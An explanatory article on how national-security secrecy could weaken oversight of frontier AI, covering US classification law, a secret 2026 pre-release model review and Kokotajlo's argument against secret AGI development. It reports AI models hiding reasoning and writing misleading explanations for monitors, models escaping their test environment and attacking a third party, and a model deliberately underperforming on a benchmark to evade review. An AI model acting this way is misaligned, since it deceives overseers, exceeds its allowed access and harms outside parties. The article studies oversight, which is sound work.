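# National-security secrecy and the oversight of frontier AI

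## What are national-security secrecy and oversight of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies and projects that build them. National-security secrecy means withholding information on the ground that disclosing it would harm national security. Governments have long kept troop movements, spy networks and weapon designs secret for this reason, and in 2026 the United States extended the practice to parts of its dealings with AI companies. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on June 2, set up a voluntary government review of new models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a confidential letter, and Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide.

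Oversight is how people outside a project learn what is going wrong inside it and get it corrected. With frontier AI, they need to look for two dangers in particular.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or follows rules, other than those its developers intended. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The training sometimes made the models malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code.

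Power concentration means that a few people gain control over AI, or use AI to gain control over a state or economy, and others can no longer check them. The June letter is a small example. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *License to Model* (2026), and the government gave no public reason. The example is only a small one because other people could still push back. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg printed the letter four days later. A legal technology company sued, and Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30. The letter would fit the definition much better if nobody had leaked it or gone to court.

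### How classification works

Classification is the legal marking of government information so that only cleared people with a need to know may see it. In the United States, most of the rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They are still in force, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the system.

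The power to classify belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials to whom these people delegate it in writing. Whoever uses it must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The level follows from the damage:

- Confidential: damage to national security
- Secret: serious damage
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage

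The information must also fall under one of eight subjects. Two fit AI easily: scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Secrecy normally lasts ten years, but the classifying official can set it at up to 25. People without the power to classify also produce classified documents, because anyone who summarises or restates classified material, such as an engineer writing up a classified test result, must carry its markings over.

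To read classified information, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The last condition matters for oversight because a clearance alone does not give access. A few senior officials can create "special access programs", which restrict exceptionally vulnerable information to even fewer people. In extreme cases, an agency head may give access to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office but not to the director's staff.

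Under the same order, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Enforcement of these limits is weak. People who hold classified information may challenge its classification, members of the public may request a review, and a panel of senior officials hears the appeals. By ISOO's count, that panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and over half had reached it only because an agency missed its own deadline.

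### Restricted Data: information that is "born secret"

Nuclear information has a separate secrecy regime. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, "Restricted Data" covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, while ordinary information is open until an official makes it secret. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

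The doctrine applies less automatically to private work than its nickname suggests. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data. They must make the decision in writing and may not delegate it, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The department must then publish a notice, but the notice need not reveal any details, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Can information generated by private entities*, so the public may learn that private information has become Restricted Data without learning what it is.

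Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act could apply to AI models. An answer containing bomb-making instructions might count as communicating Restricted Data even if the model had pieced the instructions together from public sources. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone run and alter it), the weights themselves might be born secret, because nobody can reliably filter what users extract from them. If the model stays on a company's servers, perhaps only its outputs would be born secret. Zhang and Henderson reason by analogy, mostly from one 1979 court case. The Act covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a discovery that a model deceives its users.

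### How far the rules extend to private AI

Ordinary classification is narrower and applies only to information that the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned. For government contractors, the eCFR's *Classification* rule adds that officials can classify something developed outside a classified contract only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. A company that trains a model with its own money, staff and data therefore holds unclassified weights and does unclassified research.

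That changes once the government takes part. If the National Security Agency tests the company's model, the government has produced the results, so officials can classify them even though the model stays unclassified. If the company then includes those results in its next safety report, the classification markings carry over to the report. A developer that works more closely with security agencies may therefore have to withhold more of what it knows about its own model.

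Patents are an old exception. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order on a private application when an agency head believes that disclosure would harm national security. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) counted over 41,000 requests for these orders from the main defence board in 40 years, and found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. An AI company can avoid this risk by keeping its method a trade secret instead of filing for a patent.

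Mark and Scher find no standing authority for the government to go further and classify AI research as such, so Congress would have to pass a statute, perhaps modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. Enforcing that statute would face challenges under the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a "prior restraint", is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let the *New York Times* print a classified Defense Department study because the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a district judge did bar *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published the material, and no higher court ruled on it.

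In September 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that AI research would meet this standard, because nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. A government lawyer would now have more evidence to show a judge, since Mythos has reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades, as HSF Kramer notes. That evidence still falls short of proving that a particular research paper would do irreparable harm.

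The constitutional protection is also uneven. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat training algorithms as speech, because engineers write them for other engineers to read, and to treat weights as closer to machine instructions. They also expect courts to protect academic research, and probably commercial research. If they are right, the government could block the release of a model far more easily than the publication of a study about how it behaves. These protections help only speakers who already have the information, so an auditor who is denied access cannot use the First Amendment to get it.

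### Secrecy on other legal grounds

Companies keep much of the information about frontier AI from outsiders as trade secrets rather than classified information. A company can withhold valuable information from competitors, and it alone decides what to withhold and when to stop. It can also withhold this information from the government. The America First Policy Institute points out that the most capable models are undisclosed and accessible only to company staff, which leaves a gap in the government's own testing. When a company gives trade secrets to an agency, the agency can withhold them from Freedom of Information Act requests. In testimony published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, a former OpenAI board member told Congress that the government has a critical interest both in protecting these secrets and in understanding what the companies are building, and that it can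 pursue both at once.

Companies ask employees and outside testers to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the usual penalty for breaking one is a civil suit. People who receive a security clearance also sign a nondisclosure agreement, but violating the secrecy rules that apply to them can bring criminal penalties.

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. The June letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The government does not make these letters public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never before used export controls to keep foreigners from using a frontier model, and the legal basis is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether typing a prompt and reading the answer "releases" any technology, since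 the user never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers in bulk. The letter affected oversight because it covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, so foreign safety researchers lost access.

Security framing means presenting an AI question as a matter of national security, which moves it to security agencies and their usual practices. It needs no legal instrument. RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls this securitisation in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a process in which officials recast an issue as a threat so urgent that a narrower circle may decide it, outside the usual expectations of debate and disclosure. RUSI contrasts the American review, which has a classified threshold, with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets regulators demand access to models, but under published powers.

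### Four channels of oversight

Outsiders learn of a problem, and get it corrected, through outside testing, publication, whistleblowing and public accountability.

In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer examine the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They can find what the developer overlooked or preferred not to look for. They can test only the model the developer gives them, and only for as long as it allows. RUSI reports that there is no consensus in the field on how much access is enough.

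Publishing a method and its result lets outsiders check them, which can expose errors in the tests themselves. An evaluator who keeps a result private may misread it for years. The insecure-code experiment is public, so any laboratory able to retrain a model can repeat it and look for the cause.

Some facts are about people rather than models, such as a manager suppressing a warning or a team running a test and shelving it. Examining the released product would not reveal these facts, and the people involved are unlikely to publish them. They come out through whistleblowing, when an insider reports them.

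Public accountability is the duty of those in charge to explain themselves to legislatures, courts, the press and voters, who can impose consequences. It is suited to finding misuse of official power. The testers of Fable 5, however skilled, could not have settled whether Commerce had the legal authority to send its letter. A judge can settle that and, unlike testers and whistleblowers, can order somebody to stop. But judges and legislators rarely discover technical facts themselves, so they depend on the other channels for them.

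### Three kinds of secret

"Secrecy about AI" covers information whose disclosure would do very different amounts of harm. The case for secrecy is clearest for technical content, such as model weights or a working exploit (code that breaks into a system through a flaw). Anyone who obtains these can use them immediately, and nobody can take them back.

Unlike technical content, a finding about a model's behaviour describes what the model does without supplying the means to do it, for example that it deceives its testers or that a safeguard often fails. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes unreleased models inside companies that badly need protection from theft, but whose dangers are invisible to the public, policymakers and auditors. A company can protect such a model's weights and still disclose findings about its behaviour. Findings and technical content can be hard to separate,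 though. The dispute over Fable 5 concerned a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The fact that the safeguards can fail is a finding, while the exact method that makes them fail is technical content.

Secrecy can also cover the rules and outcomes of decisions, including the threshold a model must pass, who applies it, which models passed and on what conditions. Semafor reported that the White House does not plan to publish the details of its framework for evaluating models, and a Semafor columnist observed that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. Hiding the test questions is reasonable, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. It is much harder to see how this justifies hiding the result or which office decided it.

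American classification law leaves room for these distinctions. Under a 2009 executive order, agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified, and they should move a small classified portion to an annex whenever practicable. Other provisions make it harder to separate classified from unclassified material. The "capabilities" of systems are a classifiable subject, so a finding about what a model can do may qualify by itself. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that they do not reveal individually, so a list of a model's known failures could become classified even if every entry was already public.

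## Why might secrecy weaken several checks at once?

Each of the four oversight channels can fail for its own reasons. An outside tester may run out of time, or an employee may stay silent for fear of losing a job. As long as the reasons are separate, one channel can still catch a problem that another misses. But secrecy could be a common cause that makes several channels fail together, because all four depend on information getting out of the project.

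### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI progress at OpenAI before he resigned, and he now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In April 2025 he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument has five premises:

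1. Companies hide their most advanced capabilities for months. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between the first appearance of a capability and its public announcement. He predicted that an AGI project would try to keep its secret for longer, while using the AI to build stronger AI.
2. Only a few dozen people inside the project judge whether the latest AI is aligned.
3. A similarly small group, made up of company leaders and selected officials from the executive branch, reads their reports and decides which worries to act on.
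4. The White House brings in few outside experts, because each one might leak.
5. The President sees an insider who speaks out as a traitor.

The gap of three to nine months was an estimate of how things stood in 2025. Everything else in the list is a forecast.

Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders to tell the President for their own protection. If they did not and somebody reported them, the President might shut the project down. If they had already asked for help keeping the technology from China, the President would probably side with them.

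This small circle would have to settle hard questions, including whether the AI should side with the company or the government if they disagree, and whether an AI that behaves well is only pretending. It would also have to decide whether making the AI's thoughts easier to monitor is worth a long and costly retraining.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is superhuman AI that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is aligned. Some alignment failures are fairly easy to find because the AI doesn't hide them. Others lead the AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few failures of this second kind, and even one could be catastrophic once an AI is more capable than its overseers and has broad access to a company's systems. The few dozen people judging whether the AI is aligned would also have a motive to believe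 that the methods they had approved were sound.

If the AI instead turns out to be aligned, the same few people control an obedient system far more capable than anything outsiders have. They could use it to take over the government or, less drastically, ask it how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they made earlier. The dangers of a misaligned AI and of people misusing an aligned one both arise because nobody outside the group can check either the AI or the group.

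Kokotajlo says he is not confident in all this. In a footnote, he gives rough probabilities for different kinds of misalignment, but they sum to 95% and include a type he never defines, so they add little to the argument.

Companies have commercial reasons to hide what their models can do, so much of the argument would hold without national-security secrecy. National security makes the most difference to the experts and the whistleblowers. A company that only wants to protect trade secrets can still invite auditors under a nondisclosure agreement. Once officials regard the project as a national-security asset, they may see each auditor as a possible leak to a foreign power and an employee who speaks out as a traitor.

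### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race to build AGI, and the winner would be somebody who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, so announcing a milestone would change little. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public does not, as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress stayed uninformed.

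He had hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but he now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse it. He had also seen openness as a choice between total secrecy and publishing everything. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists cannot get the weights.

This reversal depends largely on the claim about rivals, which is also a forecast. If announcements do make rivals speed up, his earlier worry applies again.

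### The gap between internal and public models

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists some known cases of companies using models before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch and GPT-5 for at least three weeks. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate may therefore be too high for the later models. But companies reveal these dates only for models they announce, so a model that stays hidden for a year, or permanently, does not appear in the figures.

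By November 2026, the gap between unreleased and public models seemed large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

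The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot measure the gap, but they can see some of what the hidden models produce. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anyone with the right training can check these proofs, but the proofs don't show whether the models deceive their testers.

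A delay of fixed length also hides more as progress speeds up. Cleo Nardo gives an example in *Model access for third-parties* (2026), using figures from an AI Futures Project model. The model projects that in February 2029 the best internal AI will speed up software research 84-fold, while the three-month-old AI available to outsiders will speed it up 9-fold. By May the figures are 1,700-fold and 84-fold, so the same three-month delay puts outsiders at a disadvantage of about 20 times, up from about 9. These numbers are very speculative, and Nardo thinks they overstate the gap, because outsiders will often work on tasks where AI helps less. The same effect would appear in a milder form whenever growth is faster than exponential.

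The delay before a model's release may also grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a leading company will have less and less reason to release its best model. He says a release takes work on safeguards, legal questions and product design, which slows the company's own research. Each release might also provoke a public or government reaction, especially if it threatens jobs.

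Researchers disagree about how far access to advanced AI models will be restricted. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research models for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. The interviewers had invited 182 people, so those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

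The reasons given in the interviews were mostly commercial. Protecting a competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews and scarce computing power in 10, while security and the spread of capabilities came up in only six. The need for money, which pushes companies towards release, also came up in 10. Ending national-security secrecy would therefore leave most of the gap in place. Governments could still widen it, and Nardo expects longer delays mainly because officials will play a bigger role in decisions about release.

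Hidden models can already do harm. In a letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in August, senators describe how OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into a third party's network without being instructed to. That break-in had a victim outside the company who could notice it, but a model that sabotaged an internal safety test would leave no such victim. Kwon and Casper add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies use internal models to build later public ones, so choices that no outsider can examine shape the models the public eventually uses.

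### The double black box

Kokotajlo writes about the secret development of AI, while the law professor Ashley Deeks, in Just Security, writes about the government's secret use of it. She argues that national-security decisions are already hard to see into because officials classify so much, congressional committees have few staff and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. AI systems are also hard to see into, since even their programmers generally cannot tell why a system made a particular recommendation. When an agency uses such a system in classified work, Deeks calls the result a "double black box".

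Suppose an AI system wrongly identifies a person in drone footage as a threat, and the military strikes that person. If a human analyst had made the mistake, a cleared investigator could ask the analyst to explain. If the AI made it, the investigator might see every file and still not find out why. It would also be harder to say who was at fault, since the officer relied on the system and the programmers never saw the footage.

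Giving a few cleared people full access would only partly solve this problem. They could see classified information, but clearance would not make the AI's behavior explainable. The AI may even deceive them. According to Mills's sources, researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write misleading "cover story" explanations for human monitors.

Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, and that people with different missions and ambitions help correct for both. She does not assume that officials have bad intentions.

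### An illustration with invented numbers

The chance that a problem escapes notice depends on whether the channels fail separately or together. Suppose they work independently, and that outside testing catches a given problem with probability 0.5, publication with 0.4, and whistleblowing and public accountability with 0.3 each. The problem escapes only if all four miss it, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 14.7%.

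If each channel is unavailable 30% of the time, independently of the others, their chances of catching the problem fall to 0.35, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.21. The problem then goes undetected 0.65 × 0.72 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 29% of the time.

Finally, suppose secrecy disables all four channels together, again 30% of the time. Every problem escapes during that 30%, and the original 14.7% escape during the other 70%, so the overall share that escapes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.147, or about 40%. Each channel is down as often as before, but all four are now down together 30% of the time, compared with less than 1% when they fail independently.

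The same model can cover two problems at once, misalignment and abuse of power, if we assume for simplicity that each channel is equally likely to catch either. Under the common cause, both escape detection with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.147² = 32%. If each still escaped 40% of the time but the two escapes were independent, both would escape only 16% of the time. The common cause therefore doubles the chance that both problems go undetected, because the secrecy that hides one also hides the other.

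| How the channels fail | A given problem escapes | Both problems escape |
|---|---|---|
| No secrecy | 14.7% | 2% |
| Each channel fails separately, 30% of the time | 29% | 11% |
| All four fail together, 30% of the time | 40% | 32% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. It also assumes that the channels work independently when open, which overstates their combined chance of catching a problem. Judges and legislators depend on the other channels for facts, so when one channel misses a problem, another is more likely to miss it too.

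### Some channels may stay open

Secrecy need not shut off every check at once, and so far it has not. More than two dozen people talked to Mills, and the June letter to Anthropic reached the press within days. Delaney and colleagues explain that California and New York require developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, although companies may redact what they publish. The forecast that officials will keep outside experts away also looks doubtful for now. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

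Deeks also counts foreign allies, American states and technology companies as less obvious checks. They often hold information or infrastructure that the federal government needs, which gives them some leverage over what it does in secret.

If secrecy in this illustration still applies 30% of the time but closes only testing and publication, a given problem escapes 25% of the time instead of 40%, and both problems escape together about 9% of the time instead of 32%. Two weak channels therefore make a large difference when the stronger ones are closed.

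These checks might weaken, though. Without published results, officials can more easily dismiss a whistleblower as mistaken, and a legislator may not know what to ask. Kokotajlo's forecast is also about a future AGI project, which officials might guard far more closely than today's models.

### A small team may be more expert

A team with security clearance could examine a model's weights, training records and internal logs, while outsiders may get only a public version with extra safeguards. A few people with that access might learn more about the model than thousands of outsiders.

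In the illustration, the four open channels together catch about 85% of problems, so a team working alone would have to catch about 85% to make up for losing them. That seems possible when the team is testing whether a model can write a working exploit, because the team can run the exploit and see whether it works. Testing whether a model is hiding its goals is much harder, because a model that passes every test might be aligned or might just be good at passing tests.

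Kokotajlo guesses that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety research. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* argues that only one company can be in the lead, so most good safety researchers will probably be working somewhere else when their work matters most. Even inside the leading company, managers may restrict the best model to a small group.

The team may also come to depend on the AI it is judging. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo compared the future role of humans to that of a board of directors in a company made up entirely of AIs, where they would rely on AI-generated explanations to understand what is happening. Even an expert team has no way to stop the project's leaders from abusing their power if it reports only to them.

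### Openness may speed up rivals

In the online discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one commenter objected that American companies do not spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so openness might tell competitors a lot they do not already know. It could point them to the right line of research, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the leader's outputs. The commenter thought the disagreement might be about how much openness would speed competitors up.

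The reply was that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but that the test for a rule binding every company is whether the leading company would really spend more on safety if its competitors were further behind. The second part of the reply was that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on already, while everybody else finds it easier to dismiss the news as hype because no credible source confirms it.

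According to a follow-up comment, sharing might speed up the whole field, or slow it down by making research secrets less worth paying for. It might also be better for information to flow from reckless companies to careful ones, but not the other way. The commenter put the chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse at 2% to 20%, but still leaned towards thinking transparency would increase safety spending.

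Kokotajlo wants companies to let thousands of outside researchers use their internal models, which also raised a concern about misuse. Defenders of the idea answered that companies could monitor this use closely. The person who raised the concern agreed that monitoring could work well, especially if companies limited how much each researcher could use the models and had people read about one in a thousand transcripts.

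The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. When a lead is this short, there is less for secrecy to protect. But this figure compares released models, which rivals can copy from, so a company that released nothing might stay ahead for longer.

The argument about rivals is strongest for technical content, such as research methods and weights, and much weaker for findings about a model's behaviour.

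### Secret development may be impossible

Kokotajlo concedes that a company could not hide AGI if training it required, for example, millions of interactions with customers. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted companies could stay quiet, since insiders leak, companies like to boast, and investors want to see revenue. One interviewee expected the FBI to raid a company that tried. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay thought progress was predictable enough for outsiders to guess what a company a few months ahead had achieved.

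Even a correct guess about what a company has built does not give outsiders enough information for oversight. They might infer that a model has a better memory without knowing whether it lies about its goals. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what is running inside. If AI research becomes very fast, keeping a secret for a few months may be enough to cause harm.

Secrecy may also get easier as AI replaces staff, because a project that needs fewer people has fewer who might leak or object. A company can also log what its AI systems do far more thoroughly than it can monitor employees. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Hobbhahn.

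Another commenter on the essay suggested that a misaligned AI would prefer secrecy, and could encourage its overseers to keep quiet and help them get out of any promise to disclose. If so, a misaligned AI could cause secrecy as well as benefit from it.

### Openness may not prevent concentrated power

The most pessimistic commenter on the essay argued that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent AI holds the power, whether or not the public is watching. If the developers tell the President, the power passes to the President. If they go public and try to let humanity decide, the government may take over the process, and nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of billions of people. Someone else suggested pausing AI development until such a method exists, but the pessimist doubted that governments would adopt the method even if it did.

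Kokotajlo himself expects the same tiny group to make the decisions even if companies adopt all his proposals, so openness alone would not be enough. But people who learn of an abuse early can sue, vote or refuse to cooperate while they still have the power to do so.

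## How does the United States' secret review of frontier models work?

The arguments so far are mostly forecasts, but the review that Executive Order 14409 created in June 2026 is a working example of government secrecy about frontier AI. Anybody can read the order, but only a small group has seen the threshold that decides which models the review covers, the framework that companies agreed to, or the list of organisations that get new models early.

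### What the order says

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, measures "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives this determination to the Director of the National Security Agency, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls this a significant choice because it puts an intelligence agency, instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute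 of Standards and Technology (NIST), in charge of evaluating commercial products.

The extent of the Director's power is a little unclear. Read literally, the sentence covers only where the threshold lies. Ropes & Gray take it to cover whether each model meets the threshold too, but the part of the order about individual models says only that developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out.

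The framework lets a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and nondisclosure.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get the model before everyone else.

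The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have it to themselves. This head start is meant for defense. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a bank or an electricity company can use it to fix its own systems before criminals get the same tool.

Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but the clause does not stop them from using another law, as Commerce did ten days later with its export-control letter to Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under this clause.

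The order does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming during its 30 days, nor does it require a report to Congress or the public. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

### The review measures hacking ability, not misalignment

The order never mentions misalignment. A cyber benchmark shows whether a model can break into a computer when asked, but not whether it would do so without being asked.

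In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment without being asked to. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the review, summarises the findings of two independent research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate. About 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A good cyber benchmark might have shown that these models were capable of such an attack, but another model with the same scores might not have broken out.

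A model can also do serious damage before the review begins, because the government's access period is counted back from a planned release. The attack happened during internal testing. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents caused by unreleased models.

A misaligned model could avoid the review by deliberately scoring below the threshold on the cyber benchmark.

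In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, places the order within an apparent policy shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. A presidential memorandum of June 5 does call for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it applies to systems that national-security agencies adopt for their own use.

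Government testers may still look for misalignment during the 30 days, since the order does not forbid it. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about their training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But if the testers find signs of deception, the order provides no way for outsiders to learn of it.

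### A finished framework that few people have read

Officials completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House went through the framework with a larger group that included Microsoft, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies present agreed to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff also took part in the meetings.

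Even these companies may not have a copy. Industry representatives saw a draft and sent back changes, but Axios's sources said in September that they were essentially relying on memory. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that smaller companies and open-source developers mostly had no part in the preview.

The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks. According to sources cited in Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". If they are right, this definition is vaguer than the order's, which covers only cyber capability, and it could include other dangers. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt.

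Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects further details from press reports. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model in a high-security environment that logs all access. The company's employees would have restricted access to the model during the 30 days. This should make theft harder, but it could also interrupt the company's safety testing shortly before release, depending on how strict the restriction is and whether safety staff are exempt.

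At first, the White House gave no security reason for withholding all this. An unnamed official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026), reporting on the August 4 meeting, could not tell whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress were still asking about it in October.

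### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the review. It asked for the same about Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse, set up under the same order, where companies and agencies share newly discovered software flaws. It accepted that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified and did not ask for them.

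The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". On September 1, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to hand over by September 30 whatever they could not justify withholding. It argued for haste because companies release new models every few weeks or months, so each model would pass through the review before anyone outside could examine the rules.

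The first records, 132 pages with nearly all the text blacked out, arrived in mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus reports that he could learn little from them except that the President's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told him that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. The common-cause argument links roughly these two dangers.

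Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents anyway. Its letter of October 30 came with a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld document and the legal ground for withholding it. The news site Bot Mutiny, in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), gives the contents. The agencies had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and withheld every page:

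- "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages, dated July 31, under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- A draft of an executive order on AI security, seven pages, dated May 24, under Exemption 5.
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release, 46 pages, dated June 25 to September 17, under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

Although the pages were blacked out, the index shows that officials were approving partners five weeks before the framework existed. The government says it derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office, so the choice apparently starts with a developer's own customers. An organisation that does not already buy from a frontier company may therefore have little chance of becoming a partner, however useful its access would be for defence.

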